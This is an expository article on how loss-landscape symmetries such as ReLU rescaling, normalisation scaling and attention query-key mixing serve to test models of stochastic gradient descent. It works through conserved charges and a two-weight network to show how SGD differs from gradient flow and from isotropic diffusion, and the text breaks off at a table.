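# Loss-landscape symmetries as probes of stochastic gradient descent

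## What are loss symmetries, and which models of SGD do they test?

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A loss symmetry is a transformation of the weights that leaves the loss on every example unchanged. Most networks have many loss symmetries because of their structure. For example, doubling the weights into some kinds of neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output.

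Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training such networks, but theorists only partly understand it. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) argue in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that loss symmetries are an essential probe of how SGD works, a claim they first made in 2023. They reason that SGD differs most from a simple diffusion process, which theorists often use to model it, when the loss has symmetries.

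### The SGD update and its noise

Write θ for the list of all the weights and ℓ(θ, z) for the loss on training example z. The training loss L(θ) is the average of ℓ(θ, z) over the training set. Its gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing ∇L takes a pass through all the data. SGD avoids this by drawing a random minibatch B of S examples and using the average gradient on those examples, g_B(θ), instead:

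θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η g_B(θ_t)

The number η is the learning rate. Since g_B depends on the luck of the draw, it helps to split it into its mean and a remainder, as Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, do:

g_B(θ) = ∇L(θ) + ξ_B(θ)

The remainder ξ_B is the minibatch noise. It averages to zero over all possible draws. The noise covariance describes its size and shape:

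Σ(θ) = E_z[∇ℓ(θ, z) ∇ℓ(θ, z)ᵀ] − ∇L(θ) ∇L(θ)ᵀ

Here E_z means the average over training examples. Σ(θ) is a matrix with one row and one column per weight. Its diagonal entries measure how much the gradient for each weight varies from example to example, and its off-diagonal entries measure how the gradients for two weights vary together. If SGD draws its examples independently, the covariance of ξ_B is Σ(θ)/S. For example, if a model has one weight and two training examples, whose gradients at the current weight are 1 and 3, then ∇L is 2, Σ is 1, and a minibatch of one example gives a gradient of 2 − 1 or 2 + 1.

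Σ(θ) changes with the weights and is rarely the same in all directions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a 2026 review, counts extreme anisotropy (strong dependence on direction) as a defining feature of SGD noise. Linear regression shows why we should expect this. The gradient on each example is a multiple of that example's input vector, so with n examples and more than n weights, the noise is zero outside a subspace of at most n dimensions. If the model fits every example perfectly, every per-example gradient is zero, and so is the noise.

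### Four simplified models of training

The usual reason for not studying the SGD update directly is that doing so is very difficult (Perko, 2025, *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*). In continuous time, theorists can use differential equations. A simplified model also isolates causes. If a model with noise and one without it end up in different places, the noise is responsible.

The simplest of these models is gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps on the full data. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) partly supports it with basic experiments in which making the steps of full-data gradient descent smaller often changed the path only slightly. But gradient flow can't be used to predict how many steps training will take. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) notes that it also leaves out finite steps, minibatch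 noise, momentum (a running average of past gradients) and weight decay (a steady pull of all the weights towards zero).

Full-data gradient descent restores the finite steps but still has no noise. To include noise, theorists generally use a stochastic differential equation. The minibatch gradient is an average over many examples, so by the central limit theorem its error should be roughly Gaussian and can be represented by Brownian motion W. In a short time dt, Brownian motion adds an independent Gaussian kick with variance dt to each coordinate. The models differ in how they shape these kicks.

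| Model | Equation | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | dθ = −∇L dt | the average gradient | finite steps, all noise |
| Full-data gradient descent | θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t) | the average gradient, finite steps | all noise |
| Isotropic diffusion model | dθ = −∇L dt + s dW, with s a constant | the average gradient, randomness of a chosen strength | separate steps, the shape of the noise, its dependence on θ |
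| Stochastic gradient flow | dθ = −∇L dt + √(TΣ(θ)) dW | the average gradient, SGD's own noise covariance at every θ | separate steps, everything about the noise beyond its covariance |

The T in the last row is the noise level, T = η/S. One SGD step corresponds to a time η, during which the noise term in stochastic gradient flow builds up a covariance of η · TΣ = η²Σ/S. The random part of one SGD step, ηξ_B, has the same covariance, so T is the right factor. If the batch size and the learning rate are multiplied by the same number, T doesn't change. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives the linear scaling rule from this fact. Practitioners use the rule to raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

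The isotropic diffusion model is the "simple diffusion process" in the claim by Ziyin, Li and Ueda. Physicists call it Langevin dynamics, the motion of a particle in a uniform heat bath, and its theory is well developed. *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020), for instance, models SGD as a diffusion whose noise coefficient is just the square root of the learning rate. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026), however, argues that the evidence on the structure of gradient noise rules out an accurate description by isotropic Brownian forcing. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien want a model of SGD to match its average motion, its noise covariance, and the directions its noise spans. The isotropic model matches only the average motion.

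Approximation theorems give the same guarantee to models with matched noise, isotropic noise and no noise at all, so they can't settle which is best. Over a fixed stretch of training time, the expected value of any smooth function of the weights under SGD differs from its value under gradient flow by an amount that shrinks in proportion to η. Perko points out that the same order of accuracy holds for diffusions with drift −∇L and any sufficiently regular noise covariance proportional to η. To reach the next order, where the error shrinks like η², one has to use Σ(θ) *and* add a correction −(η/2)∇²L∇L to the drift, where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The noise can still matter when the order of accuracy is the same. In Perko's linear regression example, the stochastic models were usually closer to SGD than gradient flow was. But the order of accuracy alone cannot show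 whether the shape of the noise matters. The guarantee also covers only a fixed time, and small differences may add up over a long training run.

Even stochastic gradient flow is an idealisation. SGD approaches it only as η goes to zero, but *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) notes that T then goes to zero as well, leaving only gradient flow. At large learning rates the approximation can fail outright. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) acknowledges this but cites experiments in which such equations closely match the optimisers they approximate on several kinds of network, including image classifiers. Some measurements also suggest that gradient noise has heavier tails than a Gaussian. In practice, SGD usually runs through the whole data set before it reuses an example, so its draws are not independent, although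 the standard derivation assumes they are.

### What counts as a loss symmetry

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, define a symmetry through the loss on each example. A transformation Q of the weights is a loss symmetry if

ℓ(Q(θ), z) = ℓ(θ, z) for every θ and every example z.

A loss symmetry must leave the loss unchanged on every example, not just on average. For example, if a model has one weight and two training examples, with losses θ and −θ, the average loss L is zero for every θ. Shifting θ therefore leaves L unchanged, yet SGD with a minibatch of one moves θ by η in a random direction at every step. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call an invariance that holds only on average a distribution symmetry. The arguments about SGD need a loss symmetry because it rules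 out noise along the flat direction.

In most cases the symmetry comes from the architecture. The transformed network computes the same function, so its loss is the same on any example. The symmetry can also come from the loss alone. For instance, some methods for learning without labels use a loss that depends only on the inner products between a linear network's outputs, so rotating all the outputs together changes the function but not the loss. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) also distinguishes symmetries that hold for one data set from those that hold for all data sets. A symmetry that holds for all data sets also holds for each example, since a data set may consist of a single example.

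### Four types, with an example of each

*Rescaling* is a symmetry of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If w is the weight into a neuron and u the weight out of it, the neuron contributes u·ReLU(wx) to the output. With u = 3, w = 4 and x = 2, the contribution is 3 · ReLU(8) = 24. Doubling u and halving w leaves it unchanged, since 6 · ReLU(4) = 24. For x = −2 it is zero both times. Any positive factor λ works in place of 2, because ReLU(λa) = λReLU(a). If the neuron has a bias term, it must be scaled by the same factor as w. A layer of d such neurons has d independent rescalings. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that the symmetry fails for activation functions without this proportionality, such as the sigmoid and tanh. For tanh, flipping the signs of u and w together still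 leaves the contribution unchanged.

*Scaling* multiplies one group of weights by a positive constant, without changing any others. It leaves the loss unchanged when those weights feed into a normalisation layer, which subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a layer with two neurons produces 1 and 3 on some example. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so layer normalisation returns −1 and 1. Doubling all the weights into the layer changes the raw values to 2 and 6, with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so the normalised values are still −1 and 1. Batch normalisation does the same for one neuron across the examples in a minibatch. Each example's output then depends on the other examples, so the invariance applies to the loss of each minibatch as a whole.

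*Invertible mixing* arises wherever a network multiplies two weight matrices with nothing nonlinear in between. In a two-layer linear network with output W₂W₁x, replacing W₁ with BW₁ and W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix B, because B⁻¹B cancels. The attention layers of transformers have the same structure. They score each pair of tokens by the inner product of a query vector and a key vector, and the score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product.

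The textbook version doesn't fully hold for many recent models, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position (rotary embeddings). B must then commute with those rotations. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), this means that queries and keys can be rotated jointly only within separate two-dimensional planes. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) shows that multiplying queries by c and dividing keys by c is still an exact symmetry in a modern block with rotary embeddings, provided that all query matrices that share a key matrix are multiplied by the same factor.

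*Permutation* is the most general of the four and holds for any activation function σ. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes the order of the terms in u₁σ(w₁x) + u₂σ(w₂x). Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The symmetry is discrete, because two neurons cannot be partly swapped, so it creates copies of each solution but no flat direction.

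Applying any of the three continuous types of symmetry to one point in every possible amount traces out a symmetry orbit, on which the loss is constant. For the ReLU neuron with u = 3 and w = 4, the orbit is the curve of all positive pairs with uw = 12.

### Implicit bias and flat directions

A large network usually has many weight settings that fit the training data equally well. Implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency to reach particular ones, even though the loss is the same at all of them. Consider a linear model with two weights and one training example, with loss (θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)². The loss is zero whenever the weights add up to 2. The gradient is always parallel to (1, 1), so gradient flow from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and from (1, 0) it ends at (1.5, 0.5). The algorithm and the starting point together determine which solution is reached, and this can affect predictions on new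 inputs. For an input where the model's output is θ₁, these two solutions predict 1 and 1.5.

Noise can change which solution training reaches. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) compares gradient flow with stochastic gradient flow in linear models whose coefficients are products of weights. With the noise, training tends towards sparser solutions, which have more coefficients at or near zero. A model of SGD with the wrong noise may therefore predict the wrong solution.

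All points on a symmetry orbit have the same loss on every example. Let J(θ) be the direction of the orbit at θ, which is (u, −w) for the ReLU neuron. Then ∇ℓ(θ, z) · J(θ) = 0 for every example z. Gradient flow therefore has no velocity along the orbit, which keeps quantities such as u² − w² constant. Kunin and colleagues likewise conclude that Σ(θ)J(θ) = 0, so minibatch noise has no component in the direction J(θ) either. The isotropic diffusion model, by contrast, adds equal noise in all directions, including J(θ). If the weights drift along an orbit in SGD without weight decay, the finite steps and the noise must be the cause, because the loss has no slope in that direction.

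## What stays constant along a symmetry when training has no noise?

Gradient flow never has any velocity along a symmetry orbit. To get a measurable quantity from this, we need a function of the weights that gradient flow cannot change. Many loss symmetries have such a function, called a charge. The derivation takes four steps, and the last sometimes fails.

### From a symmetry to a charge

1. Write the symmetry as a family of transformations Q_s, where s is the distance moved along the orbit and Q_0 changes nothing. For the ReLU neuron with outgoing weight u and incoming weight w, Q_s(u, w) = (eˢu, e⁻ˢw).
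2. Differentiate the symmetry condition. Since ℓ(Q_s(θ), z) is the same for every s, its derivative with respect to s is zero. At s = 0, the chain rule gives ∇ℓ(θ, z) · J(θ) = 0, where J(θ) is the derivative of Q_s(θ) at s = 0. For the ReLU neuron, J = (u, −w).
3. Average over the training examples to get ∇L(θ) · J(θ) = 0.
4. Integrate. If there is a function C(θ) whose gradient is J, then along gradient flow dC/dt = ∇C · dθ/dt = −J · ∇L = 0, so C is constant.

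Nguyen and Montúfar prove the converse of step 2. If the gradient is perpendicular to a smooth field J at every θ, then moving along J leaves the loss unchanged, at least for short distances.

For the ReLU neuron, C = ½(u² − w²) works, because its derivatives with respect to u and w are u and −w. The balance gap u² − w² is therefore constant. We can also see this directly in a linear network with output uwx. The gradient on any example is (w, u) times a number, and only that number depends on the data and the loss function. So u² and w² change at the same rate, and their difference stays constant.

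The conserved gap u² − w² can be enough to predict where training ends. Suppose the target function is 56x and training starts at u = 4, w = 1, where the gap is 15. Gradient flow must end where uw = 56 and u² − w² = 15, which is u = 8, w = 7. If training starts at u = 2, w = 2 instead, the network initially computes the same function, but the gap is zero and both weights end at √56, or about 7.48.

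For scale-invariant weights, such as those feeding into a normalisation layer, the symmetry multiplies w by eˢ, so J = w and C = ½‖w‖². The gradient is perpendicular to w, so gradient flow from (3, 4) stays on the circle of radius 5. The same result follows from an identity that *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) applies to models whose output is multiplied by λᵐ when all the weights are multiplied by λ. For these models, ∇L · θ equals m times the product of the output and the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Scale invariance is the case m = 0. A three-layer ReLU network without biases has m = 3, so the squared norm of all its weights is generally not constant.

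In a two-layer linear network with output UWx, replacing U with Ue^{sA} and W with e^{−sA}W leaves the product UW unchanged for any square matrix A. The direction of the orbit is J = (UA, −AW). Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, note that J is the gradient of a function exactly when A is symmetric, and that function is half the trace of A(UᵀU − WWᵀ). Since A can be any symmetric matrix, every entry of UᵀU − WWᵀ must be constant.

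To check this, let G be the matrix of derivatives of L with respect to the entries of UW. Gradient flow then gives dU/dt = −GWᵀ and dW/dt = −UᵀG. Both UᵀU and WWᵀ therefore change at the rate −(UᵀGWᵀ + WGᵀU), so UᵀU − WWᵀ is constant. The diagonal entries of this matrix are the balance gaps of the hidden neurons. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two neurons' outgoing weights minus the inner product of their incoming weights.

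With a ReLU between the layers, the symmetry allows rescaling neurons but not mixing them, so only the diagonal entries are guaranteed to stay constant. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, credit this law to Du, Hu and Lee (2018), whose subtitle, *Layers are automatically balanced*, describes one of its consequences. If the initial weights are small, these entries start near zero and stay there, so one layer cannot grow much without the other growing too. Nguyen and Montúfar trace balance conditions for purely linear networks to earlier work by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014).

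The following table lists the main charges outside attention layers.

| Part of the network | Change that leaves the loss the same | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights u | multiply u by λ, divide w and b by λ | ½(‖u‖² − ‖w‖² − b²) |
| Neuron that raises its input to the power r | multiply w and b by λ, divide u by λʳ | ½(‖w‖² + b² − r‖u‖²) |
| Weights w feeding into a normalisation layer | multiply w by λ | ½‖w‖² |
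| Two linear layers, UWx | replace U with UB⁻¹ and W with BW | every entry of UᵀU − WWᵀ |
| Biases of a softmax output layer | add the same number to every bias | the sum of the biases |

The symmetry in the last row comes from the loss function. Softmax turns a network's outputs into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the outputs, so adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. A charge can also combine linear and squared terms. In an example from Nguyen and Montúfar, a model with output w₁e^{2w₂}x has a symmetry that adds s to w₂ and multiplies w₁ by e^{−2s}. The corresponding charge is w₂ − w₁².

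### A known value to test against

An experimenter testing whether gradient flow is an adequate model of a training run would have to simulate it to predict most quantities, such as the final loss. A charge C stays constant under gradient flow, so they only need to compute it at the initial weights. This prediction doesn't depend on the data, and would hold even if someone swapped the data set halfway through, as long as the symmetry holds for every example.

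Any change in C beyond rounding error therefore measures an effect that gradient flow leaves out. In plain SGD, these effects come from minibatch noise and finite steps, which later sections separate. Momentum and weight decay can also change C, so it helps to switch them off. A constant C is weaker evidence than a change, because a run could keep C constant and still differ from gradient flow in other directions.

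The charge is also a good measure of position on the orbit. Since ∇C = J, C always increases along the orbit, at the rate ‖J‖². For example, on the orbit uw = 12 with u and w positive, the loss is constant, but each value of u² − w² occurs at exactly one point.

### Where the analogy with Noether's theorem fails

Researchers often compare these laws to Noether's theorem in physics, by which every continuous symmetry of a system's Lagrangian gives a conserved quantity. The Lagrangian is a function of position and velocity, usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, from which the system's motion can be derived. Nguyen and Montúfar point out that gradient flow is not derived from a Lagrangian, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

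For a particle of mass one, Noether's conserved quantity is v · J, the momentum in the direction of the symmetry. In gradient flow, v · J is zero wherever the weights are, so we need a conserved function of position instead. Step 4 does not always yield one.

Frictionless motion and gradient flow can have conserved quantities for different symmetries. Consider a particle sliding without friction on the loss surface of a two-layer linear network. Rotating the hidden neurons into one another preserves both the particle's speed and the loss, so the particle has a conserved angular momentum by Noether's theorem. Rescaling a neuron changes the kinetic energy, so the theorem doesn't give a conserved quantity for that symmetry. Gradient flow has a conserved quantity for the rescaling but not for the rotation.

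Nguyen and Montúfar show this with a network in which U and W are 2×2 matrices. It has eight weights and four independent symmetry directions, which correspond to four choices of A:

- The first two rescale one hidden neuron each. Their charges are the balance gaps of the two neurons.
- The third mixes the neurons symmetrically, with ones off the diagonal of A and zeros on it. Its charge is the off-diagonal entry of UᵀU − WWᵀ.
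- The fourth rotates the neurons into one another. Its direction field is not a gradient, so step 4 fails.

A field J can be the gradient of a function C only if ∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ equals ∂Jⱼ/∂θᵢ, because both would be the same second derivative of C. Under the rotation, a row (a, b) of U moves in the direction (b, −a). The derivative of the first component with respect to b is 1, but the derivative of the second with respect to a is −1, so this field is not a gradient.

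A symmetry can fail this test and still have a charge. Suppose a loss depends on two weights only through a² + b². Gradient flow then moves straight towards or away from the origin, so the angle of (a, b) stays constant, even though the rotation field (b, −a) is not a gradient. Dividing the field by a² + b² turns it into a gradient. To show that nothing similar works for the 2×2 network, we need to count all its conservation laws.

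### Counting all the laws of an architecture

Marcotte and colleagues define a conservation law as a function that stays constant under gradient flow for *every* data set. Requiring this for every data set excludes the many other constants that gradient flow has on any single data set; finding those generally amounts to solving the flow. They count a set of laws as independent if their gradients are linearly independent at every point. The square of a charge is also constant, but it is not independent of the charge and adds no new constraint.

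Their method starts by collecting all the directions in which some data set could push the weights at θ. The gradient of a conservation law must be perpendicular to all of these directions, so if there are D weights and the directions span k dimensions, there can be at most D − k independent laws.

There may be fewer laws, because combining the allowed directions can move the weights in a direction that none of them contains. When parallel parking, for example, a car cannot drive sideways, but it can end up further to the side by steering, driving forwards, steering back and reversing. An operation called the Lie bracket gives the new direction that results from alternating between two motions. Marcotte and colleagues add all such directions until the dimension stops growing, at some value k′. If k′ is the same at all points near θ, there are exactly D − k′ independent laws there.

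For the 2×2 network with matrices of full rank, the gradients span four dimensions and the brackets add one. This leaves the three charges above as the only 8 − 5 = 3 independent laws, so the rotation cannot have a charge of its own. A two-layer ReLU network without biases, with r hidden neurons, n outputs and m inputs, has (n + m)r weights, and its gradients generally span (n + m − 1)r dimensions. The brackets add no more, so the r balance gaps are the only independent laws.

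Nguyen and Montúfar use k and k′ to compare symmetries with conservation laws. Near a typical point there are D − k independent symmetry directions and D − k′ independent conservation laws. Since k′ is never smaller than k, there are never more laws than symmetry directions. Nguyen and Montúfar also show that every law comes from a symmetry. If a quantity C stays constant during training on every data set, ∇C is perpendicular to the loss gradient on every example, so moving along ∇C leaves the loss unchanged. Conversely, only symmetries whose direction fields are gradients give conservation laws.

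Some flat directions therefore have no corresponding charge, and wide linear layers have many such directions. If a two-layer linear network has r hidden neurons, at least r inputs and r outputs, and full-rank weight matrices, it has r² independent symmetry directions but only r(r + 1)/2 charges. With 100 hidden neurons, that is 10,000 directions and 5,050 charges. To detect unexpected motion in the remaining 4,950 directions, an experimenter would have to compute the gradient-flow path on the same data and compare it with the SGD path.

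The charges can still narrow down the result of training. Nguyen and Montúfar consider a 2×2 linear network that learns to multiply its input by a number α. The initial charges determine the singular values of the learned matrices, the factors by which each matrix stretches space along its main axes. If all the charges start at zero, for example, both singular values of each matrix end at √|α|. But the solutions with the same charges differ by a rotation, and the charges alone don't determine which one gradient flow reaches.

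### Deeper networks and attention

The exact counts in the 2023 paper cover only two-layer networks. For deeper linear and ReLU networks, Marcotte and colleagues computed the dimensions numerically for a sample of small ones and found no laws beyond those already known. Their theorems also assume a loss such as squared error or two-class logistic loss, and exclude the usual cross-entropy loss for several classes. In *Keep the Momentum* (2024), the same researchers extended the approach to training with momentum, where a conservation law can depend on the velocity of the weights and on time.

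An experimenter can use a known conservation law without having a complete list of them. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that a conservation law of one component still holds when the component is part of a larger network, under a mild condition on the loss used to define the law. For example, if two matrices A and B appear in a network only as the product AB, then AᵀA − BBᵀ stays constant regardless of the rest of the network. This covers LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a large model by training a low-rank product of two small matrices.

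Each attention head contains two such products, one of the query matrix Q and the key matrix K, and the other of the value matrix V and the output matrix O. If each matrix is oriented so that its columns correspond to the head dimensions, the charges are the entries of QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query matrices share one key matrix and one value matrix. QᵀQ and OᵀO are then sums over the heads in the group.

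Researchers took longer to settle whether these are all the conservation laws. Nguyen and Montúfar say that Marcotte and colleagues left the question open for standard multi-head attention in 2025, and that a 2026 proof by Tran and colleagues has a gap in its last step. Nguyen and Montúfar give their own proof for grouped-query attention, which includes multi-head attention as a special case. Their proof holds near points where all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same product QKᵀ.

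The proof covers attention without rotary embeddings. With them, most ways of mixing queries and keys are no longer symmetries, so most entries of QᵀQ − KᵀK need not be constant. But multiplying the queries by c and dividing the keys by c is still a symmetry, so step 4 gives the conserved charge ‖Q‖² − ‖K‖², with ‖Q‖² summed over the query matrices that share a key matrix.

Nguyen and Montúfar also tracked the charges in a small six-layer language model. They trained it on Shakespeare's text for 20,000 steps of plain SGD, with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay. As a control, they tracked sums such as QᵀQ + KᵀK, which can change under gradient flow. For the queries and keys, many of the charges drifted less than the sums. For the values and outputs in the second and third layers, this was true only for about the first 5,000 steps. The run had both minibatch noise and a finite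 step size, so it cannot show which caused the drift.

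## How do SGD and simple diffusion differ in a network with two weights?

A network with two weights is small enough to work out by hand, unlike the language model. Ziyin and colleagues used one in August 2023, when they first argued that symmetries are a probe of SGD. The network multiplies its input x by w and then by u, and its loss on an example is (uwx − y)², where y is the desired output. In their simulations, x is Gaussian and y equals x plus Gaussian noise. The calculations below assume that x and the noise each have mean 0 and variance 1.

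The network cannot predict the noise in y, so it does best when uw = 1. The average loss is L = (uw − 1)² + 1, and its minimum is a curve that runs through (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1), with a mirror image where both weights are negative. The curve is the floor of a valley and an orbit of the rescaling symmetry. Gradient flow keeps the balance gap u² − w² constant, and it doesn't move at all if it starts on the valley floor. From (2, ½), for example, the gap stays at 3.75.

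### What one SGD step does to the gap

Write g for the derivative of the minibatch loss with respect to the product uw. For a minibatch of one example, g = 2x(uwx − y). By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to u is wg and the derivative with respect to w is ug, so one SGD step is

u_{t+1} = u_t − ηw_t g,  w_{t+1} = w_t − ηu_t g

Squaring both equations produces the same cross term, −2ηu_t w_t g, in each. Subtracting removes it and leaves

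u²_{t+1} − w²_{t+1} = (1 − η²g²)(u²_t − w²_t)

This is exact for any learning rate and batch size. It holds for any loss that depends on u and w only through their product, not just squared error. It also holds for a ReLU neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight inside a larger network, where examples on which the neuron is off contribute zero to g.

Suppose SGD starts at u = 2, w = ½ and draws the example x = 1, y = 2. Then g = −2, and with η = 0.1 the new weights are u = 2.1 and w = 0.9. The gap u² − w² falls from 3.75 to 4.41 − 0.81 = 3.6, a drop of 4%. If the next example gives g = +2, the weights move to u = 1.92 and w = 0.48, and the gap falls by another 4%, to 3.456, even though g has the opposite sign.

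The reason is that each step multiplies the sum u + w by 1 − ηg and the difference u − w by 1 + ηg. In the example, the sum grows by 20% and then shrinks by 20%, while the difference shrinks by 20% and then grows by 20%, so both end 4% below where they started. After both steps uw is about 0.92, and the slope of the loss pushes it back towards 1. If that push happens in small steps, it hardly changes the difference between the weights, and they end up near (1.93, 0.52) instead of (2, ½), having moved along the valley floor although the loss is flat there.

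On the valley floor, g = −2xε, where ε is the noise in y, so g has mean 0 and variance 4. With η = 0.1 and a batch size of 1, the expected gap therefore shrinks by 0.01 × 4 = 4% per step and halves in about 17 steps. With a batch size of 10, the variance of g is 0.4, so halving takes about 173 steps. In practice uw doesn't stay at 1, and the expected gap shrinks faster away from the valley floor, because the mean of g² for a single example is 4 + 12(uw − 1)².

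A single step can enlarge the gap only if η|g| exceeds √2. With the numbers above, this requires |xε| to exceed 7, which happens in fewer than one step in a thousand.

SGD thus brings the gap to zero, so near the valley floor the weights are close to (1, 1). When u and w are equal, they receive the same update, so they stay equal. Their product keeps fluctuating around 1 because the noise in y never goes away.

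Stochastic gradient flow gives the same result in continuous time:

d(u² − w²)/dt = −T Var(g)(u² − w²), with Var(g) taken over single examples.

With T = 0.1 and Var(g) = 4, the gap shrinks at a rate of 0.4 per unit of time. One step lasts 0.1 units, so the gap again shrinks by 4% per step. Ziyin and colleagues point out that the equation has no Brownian term, because minibatch noise is perpendicular to the orbit. With more than one weight on each side of the neuron, noise does not necessarily equalise the two norms, and describing the drift requires a more general law.

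### The same amount of noise in every direction

The isotropic diffusion model adds independent noise of equal strength to u and w. At (1, 1), SGD's minibatch noise changes both weights by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per step. For a fair comparison, we give the isotropic noise a standard deviation of 0.2 per step too. At that point, the two kinds of noise differ only in that the isotropic noise is independent for each weight.

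Itô's lemma, the chain rule for Brownian motion, gives the change in the gap:

d(u² − w²) = 2s(u dW_u − w dW_w)

Here W_u and W_w are the independent Brownian motions that act on u and w. The slope of the loss contributes nothing to the difference u² − w² because of the symmetry. The squares of the kicks also cancel, because they raise u² and w² by the same amount on average. SGD lacks this second cancellation when u and w are unequal. Its kicks to each weight are proportional to the other weight, so the smaller weight gets the larger kicks and the difference between u² and w² tends to shrink.

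In the isotropic model, the average gap never changes, but the variance of the gap grows at a rate of 4s²(u² + w²). Kicks of 0.2 per step correspond to s² = 0.04. Starting from (1, 1), the standard deviation of the gap is at least roughly 2.3 after 17 steps and 12.6 after 500, since u² + w² is at least 2 on the valley floor. A gap of 12.6 means weights of about 3.6 and 0.28. SGD from the same starting point keeps the gap at exactly zero.

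If such a diffusion settles into a stationary distribution, it must be the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−2L/s²). For this loss, that density cannot be normalised because its integral is infinite. The density is constant along the valley floor, which is infinitely long. The valley narrows, with a width proportional to 1/u when u is large, but the integral of 1/u still diverges. The diffusion therefore has no stationary distribution, and the weights wander without limit.

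For a loss that depends only on uw, the Gibbs distribution is uniform in log(u/w), so Ziyin and colleagues are slightly wrong to describe it as uniform over all values of u² − w². Its density in u² − w² eventually falls off as 1/|u² − w²|. Their conclusion still holds, because neither this density nor a uniform one can be normalised.

### The three simulations

Ziyin and colleagues simulated training on this loss. The gap stayed constant under full-data gradient descent, diverged under the same algorithm with added isotropic Gaussian noise, and decayed to zero under SGD. After 500 steps, the SGD weights had reached a stationary distribution and fluctuated mostly across the valley, while the weights in the runs with isotropic noise were still spreading, mostly along it.

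These simulations illustrate the result, but the one-step identity and Itô's lemma already imply it. The identity also slightly qualifies the first case, full-data gradient descent. There, g is the slope of the average loss with respect to uw, so finite steps shrink the gap a little until the weights reach the valley floor, where g is zero.

Over any fixed stretch of training time, SGD differs from gradient flow by an amount proportional to η, so it approaches gradient flow as η shrinks. If one step counts as η units of time, then on the valley floor with a batch size of 1, the expected gap shrinks over one unit of time by about 33% for η = 0.1, 4% for η = 0.01 and 0.4% for η = 0.001. Under gradient flow, the gap never changes. But for any small nonzero η, SGD eventually brings it to zero, so SGD still ends up far from gradient flow. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that the difference is not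 perturbative, meaning that you can't obtain SGD's long-run behaviour by adding small corrections to gradient flow.

Motion along the valley is slow compared with motion across it. In their 2024 paper on noise equilibria, Ziyin and colleagues note that the speed at which training reduces the loss doesn't depend on the noise level, while the speed along the orbit is proportional to it. Near (1, 1), the distance from the valley floor decays at a rate of 4 and the gap at a rate of 4T, so the gap decays ten times more slowly when T = 0.1 and a thousand times more slowly when T = 0.001. With a small learning rate or a large batch, training could easily stop before the gap has closed.

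### From the example to a probe

The argument for using symmetries to study SGD goes roughly like this:

1. The loss has no slope along a symmetry orbit, on any example.
2. Any motion along the orbit must therefore come from the training algorithm.
3. SGD and simple diffusion differ most when the loss has symmetries.
4. So symmetries are an essential probe of how SGD works.

Any motion along the orbit seems to be due to the algorithm, which includes both the noise and the finite steps, and the noise depends on the data. In the two-weight network, the speed along the valley depends on how well the network can fit individual examples. If y equals x, every point on the valley floor fits every example, so g is zero there and SGD stops with whatever gap remains. The 2024 paper likewise notes that the noise-driven drift can vanish when a model fits all its training data.

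Not every symmetry distinguishes SGD from gradient flow. The symmetry of softmax biases does not, because the derivatives of the loss with respect to the biases add up to zero on every example. SGD therefore keeps the sum of the biases constant, even with large steps and noisy minibatches, just as gradient flow does. Isotropic noise would make the sum change randomly. This symmetry can therefore rule out the isotropic model, but it cannot show how SGD differs from gradient flow.

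I am more doubtful about the word "most". Ziyin and colleagues support it with the example and the infinite difference between the two long-run distributions, but they do not prove that the disagreement is smaller for losses without symmetries.

 Their own paper contains a good test case.

Before they turn to networks with several layers, they solve ordinary linear regression with one weight v and loss (vx − y)². This model has no rescaling symmetry and no valley, only a single best value, v = 1. For the data used above, their formula for the stationary distribution of stochastic gradient flow reduces to

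p(v) ∝ (1 + 2(v − 1)²)^(−1 − 1/(4T))

The isotropic model, with its noise matched to SGD's at v = 1, gives a Gaussian with variance T instead. The Gaussian has thin tails, while p(v) falls off only as a power of v, because minibatch noise gets stronger as v moves away from 1. The average loss in excess of the minimum equals the variance of v, so we can compare the two models directly:

| Noise level T | Excess loss, isotropic diffusion model | Excess loss, stochastic gradient flow |
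|---|---|---|
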